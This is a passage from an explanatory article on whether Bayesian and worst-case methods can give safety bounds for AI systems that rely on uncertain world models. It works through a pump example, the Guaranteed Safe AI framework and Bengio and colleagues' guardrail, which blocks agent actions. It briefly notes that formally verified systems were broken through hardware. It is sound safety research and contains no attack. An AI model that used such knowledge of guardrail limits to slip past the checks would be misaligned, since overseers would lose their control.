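# Uncertainty in world models: can Bayesian, ensemble or infra-Bayesian methods give worst-case safety bounds?

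## What does a safety guarantee based on a world model claim?

A safety guarantee is a mathematical statement that puts an upper bound on the probability that an AI system causes harm. When the system acts on the world, as a robot or an industrial controller does, the guarantee usually rests on a world model, a mathematical description of how actions change the world. Engineers use the world model to predict the effects of a policy, the rule by which the system chooses its actions, and then prove something about the prediction. The world model may be wrong, however, and a correct proof about a wrong model may not apply to the real machine.

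Researchers have tried several ways to build that doubt into the guarantee. Bayesian methods spread probability over many candidate models. Ensemble methods train several models separately on the same task and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Other methods replace the single probability distribution with a set of distributions, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory from AI alignment research, generalises such sets further. The test for all of these methods is whether the limit on harm still holds when the favoured model is wrong.

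Designers use world models for planning, control and training systems on imagined experience, as well as for proofs. In the literature review *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns against inferring a world model's safety from predictive accuracy alone, because errors in observation, memory or dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. For example, a model of a pump might predict the flow to three decimal places and still be badly wrong about the pressure at which the casing splits.

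### World model, safety specification and verifier

A controller may run a pump above its rated pressure when demand is high, and the owner will tolerate at most a 1% chance that the casing ruptures on such a run. A guarantee that the controller meets this limit requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model gives the chance of rupture. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes count as harm and, in this case, how much risk of them the owner accepts. The verifier is a procedure that checks whether a policy or a single action meets the specification under the world model.

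The research agenda in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier produce together. The world model can be a single model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must produce a proof certificate, a bound on a probability, or an assurance that holds in the limit. The world model should cover every future effect of the system and its environment that is relevant to the specification, and should overestimate the range of possibilities where feasible. This requirement looks by far the hardest to meet.

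The paper's appendix formalizes this. A world model is a function $m$ that takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. If the set has one member, $m$ is an ordinary probabilistic model. A specification $\psi$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy $\pi$ and a world model $m$. The verifier computes or estimates $\psi(\pi, m)$, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range. Both $\pi$ and $m$ are mathematical objects, and the formula doesn't include the actual pump. The guarantee is therefore that if the world behaves as $m$ describes, the chance of harm is at most a stated bound.

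Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and count only grades 8 to 10 as strong. The lower grades are forms of testing, from ad hoc trials up to automated searches for inputs that make the system fail. At grade 8, the tester knows after a finite run how much of the space of possibilities remains unchecked. Grade 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and grade 10 adds a proof short enough for people to check. Even a grade 10 proof that the pump ruptures at most once in a thousand runs gives no assurance about the real pump if the world model has the wrong steel.

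Testing the pump and counting ruptures would also give a result that holds only under certain conditions. If an autonomous car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, we can conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and the estimate would then no longer hold. They favour world models partly because the assumptions are at least explicit, so a regulator can challenge them.

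Some properties can be proved without a world model. An engineer can sometimes prove from the code alone that the controller never commands more than a given pressure, because this property concerns only the controller's inputs and outputs. But the engineer can't tell from the code whether the casing will hold at that pressure, because that is an outcome in the physical world.

### Six levels of world model

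Dalrymple and colleagues sort approaches to world modelling into six levels, according to how much safety each would grant if someone implemented it successfully:

- Level 0: there is no world model. Assumptions about the world sit implicitly in the training data and in the design of the system.
- Level 1: a trained simulator that works as a black box.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models. People can test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular models that humans have made, such as those in the scientific literature.
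- Level 3: one probabilistic causal model, or a distribution over several, which human experts have fully audited. Machine learning may have helped to generate them.
- Level 4: models of real phenomena together with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical law. Roughly, the simplified model never rules out anything that the detailed physics allows.
- Level 5: there is again no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

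The levels are ranked by payoff, and those with higher payoffs are generally less feasible. Engineers have written adequate models by hand for known or controllable environments, as with aircraft controllers. The authors acknowledge that this may not be possible for systems that deal with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, in which case the model must come from machine learning or some other automatic process. Many learned models are confidently wrong in novel situations. Bayesian induction, which infers a distribution over models from data, solves this problem in theory, but the exact computation is typically intractable. At Level 4, even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics.

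A single system can mix levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and much weaker models of the people around it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still lists world models with formal guarantees as challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes, as a goal, a hybrid in which an agent learns a predictive model from experience and builds a symbolic abstraction alongside it that a verifier can analyse.

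### What the engineers do not know about the pump

Suppose the pump is at Level 3, with three audited theories of what happens above the rated pressure. A theory, or hypothesis, is one of the candidate world models a learner considers. The chance that a run ends in rupture is 0.001 under theory A, 0.01 under B and 0.5 under C. The engineers gave each theory a prior weight of one third. When evidence came in, they applied Bayes' rule, multiplying each weight by the probability of the evidence under that theory and rescaling the results to sum to one. The new weights, called the posterior, are 0.90 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.01 for C. Since the prior weights were equal, the evidence must have been 90 times as probable under A as under C.

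There are two kinds of uncertainty here. Even an engineer who knew that C was true could not say whether the next run would end in rupture, because under C the outcome is something like a coin flip. That remaining randomness is aleatoric uncertainty. Not knowing which of A, B and C is true is epistemic uncertainty, which data could in principle reduce. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, gives a test for telling them apart. If you knew the exact probability distribution of the outcome, no epistemic uncertainty would remain, however spread out the distribution was.

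"Data could reduce it" needs a qualification, because *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that some epistemic uncertainty survives any amount of data of the usual kind. In the proof's central construction, a hidden bit decides what happens in one region, and all the training data come from another region, where outcomes are fair coin flips whatever the bit is. However many samples there are, the training data give no information about the bit, though a single sample from the region it controls would reveal it.

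The pump fits this construction if A, B and C differ only above the rated pressure and the controller stays below it from now on. The weights will then stay at 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 for as long as the pump runs. Rare visits above the rated pressure help only slowly. In Young's noisy version of the construction, where a fraction $\eta$ of the data come from the informative region, $n$ samples give essentially no information unless $\eta$ is at least about $1/n$. Running the pump above its rating to learn more is also dangerous, since under C half of those runs end in rupture.

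Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty for which one has no grounds to assign probabilities. The term comes from the distinction in Knight (1921), *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, between "risk", which can be measured, and "uncertainty", which cannot. The uncertainty behind the equal starting weights on A, B and C may well be of this kind. If the engineers had nothing to go on, one third each was a convention, and a different choice could change whether the result meets the owner's limit. If C starts at one half and A and B at a quarter each, the same evidence gives a weighted average chance of rupture of about 1.2%, which is over the limit. With equal starting weights, the average is under it, as shown below.

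Dalrymple and colleagues ask that a world model handle both Bayesian uncertainty, where probabilities are available, and Knightian uncertainty, where they are not. The model $m$ therefore returns a set of distributions, which may be a credal set, a closed convex set used in place of a single distribution. In their example, an accurate and interpretable model of a person is probably out of reach, so the world model may instead list a class of possible human behaviours, and the verifier must then check the specification against each of them. They call a satisfactory treatment of both kinds of uncertainty a key challenge, which remains open. A programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency aims, among other things, to build a framework that can accommodate both kinds of uncertainty by the end of 2027, according to its thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (revised May 2026).

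Another assumption, implicit in the list of theories, is realizability, which means that the true environment is one of the learner's theories. For the pump, A, B or C must be exactly right. A learner who uses Bayes' rule must also give the true theory a prior weight above zero, because no evidence can raise a weight of zero. If realizability fails, the class of theories is misspecified.

### Four forms of guarantee

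"The chance of rupture is at most 1%" can mean at least four things, depending on what it covers. The table gives the pump's figure under each meaning.

| Form of guarantee | What it ranges over | Figure for the pump | 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | All theories, each counted by its posterior weight | 0.0068 | Met |
| High-probability bound | The true theory, for all but a small share of the datasets it could generate | 0.01 if the method drops C, 0.5 if it keeps C | Depends on the method |
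| Worst case over a declared set | Every theory in the set, whatever its weight | 0.5 | Broken |
| Unconditional worst case | Every possible world | 1 | Broken |

The posterior average is $0.90 \times 0.001 + 0.09 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.0009 + 0.0009 + 0.005 = 0.0068$. Someone who trusted the weights could bet using this number alone. But almost three quarters of it comes from C, the theory with a weight of 1%, so the verdict depends heavily on whether that weight is right.

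*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a committee to contrast averaging with pessimism. The members' theories all fit the data equally well, one unknown member is right, and the committee has to judge whether an action is harmful. The member who is right may be outvoted, but if the committee adopts its most pessimistic member's prediction, it is certain not to underestimate the risk. In the pump example, the most pessimistic member is C, so the owner must keep the pressure down.

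The most pessimistic theory in a declared set gives a worst-case bound, a limit on harm that holds for every theory in the set. This bound needs no weights, which is an advantage when the prior was a convention, but it is very sensitive to which theories the set includes. Adding a theory D under which the casing always bursts, with a weight of one in a billion, raises the bound to 1 but hardly changes the average. The set therefore needs a principled way to exclude theories, and one proposal is to keep only those that remain plausible given the data.

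Realizability is sufficient for the worst-case bound but not necessary. The bound holds as long as at least one theory in the set predicts a risk at least as high as the true one. If the true chance of rupture is 0.2, none of the three theories is right, but the bound of 0.5 still holds because C overestimates the risk. The average of 0.0068 is then too low by a factor of about 30. If the true chance is 0.7, both the bound and the average are too low.

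A high-probability bound is a limit on harm, calculated from data by a method that gives a limit at or above the true risk on most of the datasets the true theory could generate. The method fails with a stated small probability. Bengio and colleagues derive bounds of this type and say explicitly that they are not hard bounds, since a smaller chance of error generally requires a looser limit. This chance of error is separate from the risk being limited. Suppose a method produces a limit of 1% that holds on 95% of datasets. On the other 5%, nothing constrains the risk, so the overall chance of rupture could be as high as $0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 1$, or just under 6%. To keep the overall chance near 1%, the owner also needs an error probability well below 1%.

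An unconditional worst-case guarantee, Level 5 on the scale of world models, must hold in every possible world. It cannot rule out an outcome like rupture, because there is always some possible world in which the casing bursts. It can cover a property of the controller's code, such as a cap on the pressure it commands, but even that proof depends on a model of the computer that runs the code. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by compromising the physical properties of the hardware.

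The remaining risk is that the declared set was wrong to begin with. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world may be too complex for any adequate model, and reply in part that the verifier can take doubt about the model into account. In their simple example, if the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and a policy provably meets its specification for $n$ steps under the model, then it should meet the specification in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, this bound is about 0.905, which allows a failure probability of about 9.5%, far above a 1% limit on harm. The example also takes $\epsilon$ as given. Because $\epsilon$ bounds the world model's own chance of error, it has to come from evidence outside the model.

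## What can a Bayesian posterior promise when the true model is among its hypotheses?

If one of the engineers' theories describes the pump exactly, realizability holds, and Bayes' rule guarantees that the learner's total forecast error over all time stays within a limit. That limit depends only on the prior weight of the true theory.

### The total error is at most ln(1/w)

A Bayesian learner forecasts with a mixture, the posterior average that came to 0.0068 for the pump. Call the mixture $\xi$, the true theory $\mu$ and its prior weight $w$. The probability that the mixture assigns to a whole sequence of observations $x_{1:n}$ is a sum with one term per theory. One of those terms is $w\,\mu(x_{1:n})$ and none is negative, so

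$$\xi(x_{1:n}) \ge w\,\mu(x_{1:n}).$$

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, calls this property dominance, and the bound needs little else.

The usual measure of error here is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the true theory assigns probability $\mu(a)$ to the next outcome $a$ and the mixture assigns it $\xi(a)$, the divergence at that step is $d = \sum_a \mu(a) \ln \frac{\mu(a)}{\xi(a)}$. It is zero when the two agree, and it grows without limit as the mixture's probability for an outcome with $\mu(a) > 0$ approaches zero. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

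The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and logarithms turn products into sums. The expected divergences therefore add up to the expected log ratio for the whole sequence, and by dominance that ratio never exceeds $1/w$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}[d_t] = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\right] \le \ln \frac{1}{w}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $n$, so the limit holds for an infinite future. The observations needn't be independent of one another either.

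The bound on total expected error stays modest even when the true theory has a tiny prior weight. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which covers every computable theory, gives a weight of roughly $w = 2^{-100}$, about one in $10^{30}$, to a theory whose shortest computer program is 100 bits long. If that theory is true, the total expected error is at most $100 \ln 2$, or about 69 nats. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, credit Solomonoff with the bound for this universal case. For the pump, where each theory began with a weight of one third, the limit is $\ln 3$, or 1.1 nats.

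The bound holds with high probability as well as on average. Hutter reports that when error is measured by the squared Hellinger distance, which is never larger than the KL divergence, the total error exceeds $\ln(1/w)$ by more than $c$ with probability at most $e^{-c/2}$. For example, the probability of exceeding it by more than 20 is below one in 20,000.

### Nothing in the bound fixes when the errors fall

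Consider two theories of a different pump. Under "sound", the casing never ruptures. Under "trap", it holds for 999,999 runs and is certain to rupture on the millionth. Trap is true and has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$. For the first 999,999 runs the theories make identical predictions, so the weights don't change and the error is zero. On the millionth run the mixture gives the rupture a probability of $2^{-100}$, so the divergence at that step is $\ln 2^{100}$, or 69 nats. This single error equals the bound on the total. The bound would also allow a hundred separate steps on which the mixture gave a probability of one half to something that was certain to happen.

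Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* bounds the total loss of a decision-maker who minimises expected loss under the mixture, where each loss lies between 0 and 1. If the true environment is deterministic and a loss-free choice always exists, the total loss is at most $2\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the true environment. With $w = 2^{-100}$ that is about 139, so if a loss of 1 stands for a burst casing, the theorem allows 138 of them. Even with a prior weight of one third, it allows two. The theorem also assumes that the decision-maker's actions don't influence the environment, but the actions of anyone running a pump do.

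The bound is also loose for a 1% limit on harm. Hutter shows that the expected number of steps on which the mixture's probability for an outcome is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $\ln(1/w)/\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a prior weight on the true model of $w = 2^{-100}$, the limit is about 690,000 steps. Most learners will do much better, but a safety case has to use the upper bound.

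A stronger assumption limits when errors can occur. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.), Hutter bounds the expected error at each step $n$ by a quantity that shrinks roughly as $\frac{1}{n}\ln(1/w)$. The assumption rules out the trap, in which the casing behaves differently on its millionth run. Chernov and colleagues point out that the universal prior is too general to allow useful statements about particular moments.

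They do bound the future error given what the learner has already seen. If every observation is the same large random-looking image, the original bound allows about six million errors, one for each bit of the image. Their bound allows only a small constant number after the first image, since that image contains nearly all the information needed to predict the rest. Their bound doesn't help with the trap, whose first 999,999 runs contain no information about the millionth. Hutter wrote in 2007 that no bounds on future error given past observations were known for general priors and classes of theories.

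### Forecasts merge, but only about the future that happens

If two engineers start with different weights on A, B and C, but both give the true theory some weight, their forecasts converge on the true probabilities and therefore on each other. Statisticians call this merging of opinions, after a theorem that Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962. The theorem covers forecasts of the whole infinite future as well as the next step, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) applies it to Solomonoff's predictor. It requires that every event with positive probability under the truth also has positive probability under each engineer's mixture, which dominance guarantees.

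The theorem gives no bound on how long agreement takes. Two engineers who gave the trap weights of one half and $2^{-100}$ would disagree about the millionth run until that run happened. More importantly for safety, the engineers come to agree only about the future under the policy in use. If the controller always stays below the rated pressure, they can disagree forever about what would happen above it. A verifier needs to answer that question to assess a new policy.

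### Does the posterior find the true theory?

A learner can forecast well without identifying the true theory. A posterior is consistent if it concentrates on the truth as data accumulate. Doob proved the classic consistency result in 1949. In the version given by *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026), the true theory is drawn at random from the prior, and the data are then drawn i.i.d. from that theory. If no two theories give the data the same distribution, the posterior converges to the true one with probability 1. Convergence may still fail for a set of true theories with prior probability 0, a limitation that *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) acknowledges.

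If the list of theories is countable and each has positive prior weight, there are no exceptions, because a theory with positive weight can't belong to a set of probability zero. Bengio and colleagues use this step to prove that the posterior on the true theory tends to 1. They also show that each observation increases the log of the ratio between the true theory's weight and a rival's, on average, by the KL divergence between the two theories.

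If A is true and the engineers run the pump above its rated pressure, each run adds about 0.69 nats of evidence against C, so the odds against C roughly double with every run. Each run adds only 0.0067 nats against B, so multiplying the odds against B by 100 takes around 680 runs.

If the data are not i.i.d., the posterior may never converge to the truth. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) gives an example where a Doob-type theorem fails for data that are independent but not identically distributed. Hutter gives a simple pair of theories with a similar problem. Applied to the pump, the chance of rupture on run $t$ is $1/(2t^3)$ under one theory and $1/(2t^2)$ under the other. Both chances shrink so fast that an endless run of safe outcomes is quite possible under either theory, and such a run would never show which one is true.

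Hutter uses the pair of theories to show that the mixture can overstate the probability of a rare event by a factor that grows without limit. If the riskier theory is true, the mixture can instead understate the risk. Suppose that theory has a prior weight of 1%. In the 36% of cases where no rupture ever occurs, its weight settles near 0.8%. The mixture's probability of rupture is then about 56 times too low on run 100, and the factor climbs towards 125 over thousands of runs. The absolute gap between the mixture's probability and the true one still shrinks to zero, as the theorems require.

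### Uncountable classes and the Diaconis-Freedman examples

Most statistical models contain a continuum of theories. If the chance of rupture can be any number between 0 and 1, no exact value has positive weight, so $\ln(1/w)$ is infinite. Hutter shows that for smooth models with $d$ parameters, the total error after $n$ runs grows without limit, but only like $\frac{d}{2}\ln n$. With one parameter, a uniform prior and a true chance of 1%, the total error after a million runs is about 8 nats.

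Doob's exceptional set matters more here, particularly when the unknown is an entire distribution that no finite list of parameters describes. In 1963 Freedman constructed a prior that gave positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, but whose posterior concentrated on a wrong distribution. Some statisticians objected that one must know the truth to build such a prior, as *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) recounts.

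Diaconis and Freedman's 1986 examples were harder to dismiss. One concerns an ordinary problem, estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution whose shape is also unknown. They found that the posterior can fail to converge to the true centre even when the distribution is smooth and peaks there. *The semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorem for models with symmetric error* (2015) reports that this surprised statisticians, who had believed that most priors work well apart from some abnormal cases.

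*A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) uses a prior that an analyst might well choose. It starts from the Dirichlet process, a standard prior over whole distributions, which requires a guess $H$ at the distribution and a number $\alpha$, the number of observations the guess counts as. An analyst who doesn't know how far to trust the guess may put a prior on $\alpha$ as well and learn it from the data. Linero saw someone do this in work he was reviewing.

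Distributions drawn from a Dirichlet process are always discrete, so samples from them tend to contain exact ties, but measurements on a continuous scale contain none. Under the model, the absence of ties is evidence that $\alpha$ is large, and a large $\alpha$ pulls the posterior towards the guess.

Suppose engineers want to learn the pressure at which casings split. The guess puts 0.1% of casings below the rated pressure, and the true figure is 5%. With a light-tailed prior on $\alpha$, such as a half-normal, the posterior converges to 5%. With an exponential prior of rate 1, it converges to about 3.4%. With a heavy-tailed half-Cauchy prior, it converges to the original guess of 0.1%, however many casings the engineers burst. This doesn't contradict Doob's theorem, because every continuous distribution lies in the theorem's exceptional set. Realizability holds only approximately here, since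 the prior covers distributions arbitrarily close to the truth but not the truth itself.

Schwartz proved in 1965 that the posterior is consistent under a stricter condition on the prior, which must give positive probability to the theories within KL divergence $\varepsilon$ of the truth, for every $\varepsilon > 0$. As *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) explains, her theorem also assumes that suitable statistical tests exist, and it improves on Doob's by covering every truth that meets the conditions. Linero's prior fails Schwartz's condition because its distributions are discrete and so have infinite KL divergence from a continuous truth. Adding prior weight to the truths where consistency fails can destroy consistency at others, as in an example by Diaconis and Freedman cited in *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification*.

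### Credible sets and confidence sets

An engineer with finite data wants a set of theories that probably contains the true one. A 95% credible set has at least 95% of the posterior weight. If the true theory is drawn from the prior, such sets contain it at least 95% of the time on average over those draws. A 95% confidence set comes from a procedure whose sets contain the true theory for at least 95% of datasets, whichever theory is true.

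In large samples from well-behaved models, the two nearly coincide. The Bernstein-von Mises theorem states that, for smooth models with a fixed, finite number of parameters, the posterior approaches a normal distribution as data accumulate. The width of that distribution depends only on the amount of data and how informative each observation is, so the prior stops mattering. If the true chance of rupture is 1%, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points after 10,000 runs, but those runs would include about a hundred ruptures, which no owner would want.

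With little data, credible sets and confidence sets can differ sharply. In the earlier example, theories A, B and C give chances of rupture of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.5, and the engineers make one run above the rated pressure. For the credible set, they keep the smallest group of theories that holds at least 95% of the updated weight. That group is A and B after a safe run, and all three after a rupture. For the confidence set, they drop any theory that gave the observed outcome a probability of 5% or less. They then keep all three after a safe run, and only C after a rupture.

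| True theory | Weight before the run | Chance that the credible set contains it | Chance that the confidence set contains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 100% | 99.9% |
| B | 0.09 | 100% | 99% |
| C | 0.01 | 50% | 100% |
| Average over the weights | | 99.5% | 99.8% |

On average, the credible set contains the true theory more than 95% of the time. But if C is true, the set excludes it half the time, and this happens when the run is safe and the engineers feel reassured. After a safe run, the riskiest theory in the credible set gives a 1% chance of rupture, while the riskiest in the confidence set gives 50%.

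The engineers need five safe runs in a row before they can drop C, so they have to risk running the pump to become confident. If C is true, the pump has only about a 3% chance of surviving all five. A Bayesian can reply that C deserves little attention at a weight of 1%. That is a good reply if the weight is based on a fact about pumps, for instance that one casing in a hundred comes from a defective batch. But if it comes from an arbitrary choice of equal starting weights, the 99.5% is not an average over any real population.

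### Why average harm is no upper bound on true harm

The same reasoning applies to the posterior average of harm. The pump's average rupture risk of 0.0068 is higher than the true risk if A is true, but it is a third too low if B is true and too low by a factor of about 74 if C is true. An average lies between the smallest and largest values that go into it, so it is not an upper bound on the true risk when the true model's risk is above average.

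Someone who trusts the weights can get a weaker statement from the average. By Markov's inequality, theories whose risk is at least 20 times the average together hold at most 5% of the posterior weight. Alternatively, the average is at least the true theory's weight times its chance of harm, so dividing the average by that weight caps that chance. If C is true, the cap is $0.0068/0.01 = 0.68$, which is above C's 0.5. The engineers don't know which theory's weight to divide by, but Bengio and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true theory's weight that holds with high probability.

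Bengio and colleagues also tested a safety rule on an agent that chose repeatedly among ten actions with uncertain rewards. A reward above a set threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode, and the rule blocked any action whose posterior average chance of explosion exceeded a limit. Over 10,000 episodes, the agent had no explosions when the limit was small but many when it was larger, and it generally earned less than an agent whose rule used the true probabilities. Even the rule with the true probabilities allowed many explosions at a limit of 10%, since an episode could last 25 steps. The test favoured averaging because the experimenters drew the truth from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior.

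The pump's owner has no such assurance. Suppose C is true and the owner approves a run above the rated pressure because the average chance of rupture, 0.0068, is under the 1% limit. Because C has a current weight of 0.01, the total future error is at most $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, and this run alone is expected to use 1.8 of them. The casing has a 50% chance of rupturing. The forecast becomes much better only after a rupture, when the weight on C rises from 1% to 74% and the average chance of rupture on another such run rises to 37%.

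## Can an action be judged by the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible?

If the pump's owner had used theory C's forecast instead of the average, the pump would have stayed below its rated pressure. But a rule based on the most pessimistic theory needs a test to exclude theories that are too implausible. Bengio and colleagues propose such a test and prove how often it keeps the true theory. They intend it for a guardrail, which checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks it if the bound on its chance of harm is too high.

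### The i.i.d. result

The simplest result assumes i.i.d. observations. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the chance of harm the theory assigns to the proposed action, and picks the theory with the largest product. After some finite number of observations, this cautious theory always assigns at least as high a chance of harm as the true theory does.

The proof is short. With i.i.d. data and a positive prior weight, the true theory eventually has the largest posterior weight and keeps it. Write $w^*$ and $h^*$ for the true theory's weight and chance of harm, and $\tilde w$ and $\tilde h$ for those of the cautious theory. Then

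$$w^* \tilde h \ge \tilde w \tilde h \ge w^* h^*.$$

The first inequality holds because $w^*$ is the largest weight, and the second because the cautious theory has the largest product. Dividing by $w^*$ gives $\tilde h \ge h^*$.

For the pump, the products are 0.0009 for A, 0.0009 for B and 0.005 for C. C has the largest product, so it is the cautious theory, and the estimate is 0.5.

However, the theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough. Suppose B is true but the early evidence happened to favour A, and the weights are 0.95, 0.049 and 0.001. The products are now 0.00095, 0.00049 and 0.0005, so the rule picks A and estimates the risk at 0.001, a tenth of its true value. The engineers can't tell from the weights whether they have enough observations. The data are also not i.i.d. when an agent chooses its actions based on what it has learned.

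### Why the true theory rarely loses most of its weight

Without the i.i.d. assumption, the posterior may never converge on the true theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory's posterior weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior weight, which is weaker than convergence but still useful for safety.

The trick is to follow the inverse of that weight. When an observation $z$ arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the true theory's weight by $\mu(z)/\xi(z)$, where $\mu$ is the true theory and $\xi$ the mixture. It therefore multiplies the inverse weight by $\xi(z)/\mu(z)$. Averaged over the observations that the true theory generates, this factor is

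$$\sum_{z:\,\mu(z)>0} \mu(z)\,\frac{\xi(z)}{\mu(z)} = \sum_{z:\,\mu(z)>0} \xi(z) \le 1.$$

Whatever has happened so far, the inverse weight doesn't rise on average at the next step. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale.

In the pump example, suppose C is true and has a weight of 0.01, so the inverse of its weight is 100. The engineers make one run above the rated pressure. Half the time the casing ruptures, C's weight rises to 0.735 and the inverse falls to 1.36. Half the time the run is safe, C's weight falls to 0.00503 and the inverse rises to 198.64. The average inverse after the run is still 100.

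Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how high a non-negative supermartingale can climb. If it starts at $W_0$, the probability that it ever reaches $\lambda$ is at most $W_0/\lambda$. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price. C began with a weight of one third, so a share priced at the inverse of C's weight started at 3. If the price had a better than 5% chance of ever reaching 60, a buyer could plan to sell at 60 and expect to get back more than 3. The price doesn't rise on average, so the chance must be at most 5%. A price of 60 corresponds to a weight of 1/60, which is 5% of C's initial weight.

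With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight. This single bound holds for all future times at once, even if the observations aren't independent.

Bengio and colleagues also show that the result can't be improved in general. Their example has two theories that differ only on the first observation. The false theory makes a 1 certain, while the true theory gives it probability $\delta$. If a 1 is observed, the true theory loses most of its weight, and later observations can't restore it. If the true theory's prior weight is small, its remaining weight is barely above $\delta$ times the prior.

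### The plausible set and its bound

The first bound on harm follows from writing the true theory's chance of harm as its product of weight and harm, divided by its weight. That product is at most the largest such product for any theory. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's weight is at least $\delta$ times its prior weight, so the true chance of harm is at most the largest product divided by $\delta$ times that prior weight. For the pump at $\delta = 0.05$, that is $0.005/(0.05 \times \tfrac13) = 0.30$. This weaker bound can easily exceed 1, in which case it is useless.

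A stronger bound uses a set of plausible theories, made up of each theory whose posterior weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it by weight. Lowering $\alpha$ expands the set from a few leading theories to many more. The set is finite because each extra member multiplies the total weight by at least $1/(1-\alpha)$, and the total can't exceed 1.

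If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory's weight never falls below $\alpha$. Since the combined weight in the test is never more than 1, the true theory is then always in the set. The highest chance of harm under any theory in the set is therefore an upper bound on the true chance of harm.

| $\delta$ | $\alpha$ must be below | Theories in the set | Bound from the set | Weaker bound |
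|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0167 | A and B | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 0.02 | 0.0067 | A, B and C | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Each row of the table uses an $\alpha$ just below the theorem's limit. The bound from the set jumps by a factor of 50 when $\delta$ passes 0.03, because C's weight has fallen from one third to 0.01, or 3% of its starting value. If C is true, the probability of a fall that deep is at most 3%. Someone who can accept being wrong 5% of the time may therefore dismiss C, but someone who can accept only 2% may not.

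This matters for the owner, whose risk limit is 1%. At $\delta = 0.05$ the bound of 0.01 just meets the limit, so the owner approves runs above the rated pressure. If C is true and the runs continue, the casing will burst sooner or later, so the chance of wrongly dropping C counts towards the overall risk. An owner who wants that risk below 1% needs a $\delta$ of about 0.01, and at that level C stays in the set until its weight falls below 0.0033. Two more safe runs would be enough, but attempting them would risk a burst.

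The bound holds for all times and all actions together, because it depends only on whether the true theory stays in the set. An agent can therefore search through thousands of candidate actions for one that passes the check, and the error probability is still $\delta$. Ordinary statistical tests lose their guarantee under that kind of search.

The right choice of $\alpha$ depends on the prior weight of the true theory, which nobody knows. This causes no difficulty with three equally weighted theories. With an infinite list, however, the prior weights must shrink towards zero, and a given $\alpha$ protects only theories whose prior weight is above $\alpha/\delta$. Protecting a theory with a prior weight of $2^{-100}$ at $\delta = 0.05$ would require an $\alpha$ of about $4 \times 10^{-32}$, and the set would then contain many theories that hardly anyone would call plausible.

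### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tried the bound on the agent described earlier, which chose repeatedly among ten actions, called arms. Each arm has a visible list of ten zeros and ones, and all the arms share one hidden list of the same length. An arm's mean reward is the number of positions where both lists have a one, and each payout varies around that mean with a standard deviation of 1. The agent has one theory for each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists, all with equal prior weight. The explosion threshold, above which a reward kills the agent, was set at the reward that the best arm offers on average, about 4.1.

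They compared four guardrails. Each one blocked any arm whose estimated chance of explosion was above a set limit, and they differed only in the estimate:

- the true chance of explosion, which only a cheating guardrail could know
- the posterior average
- the chance under the cautious theory from the i.i.d. result, although the data here are not i.i.d.
- the highest chance under any theory in the plausible set

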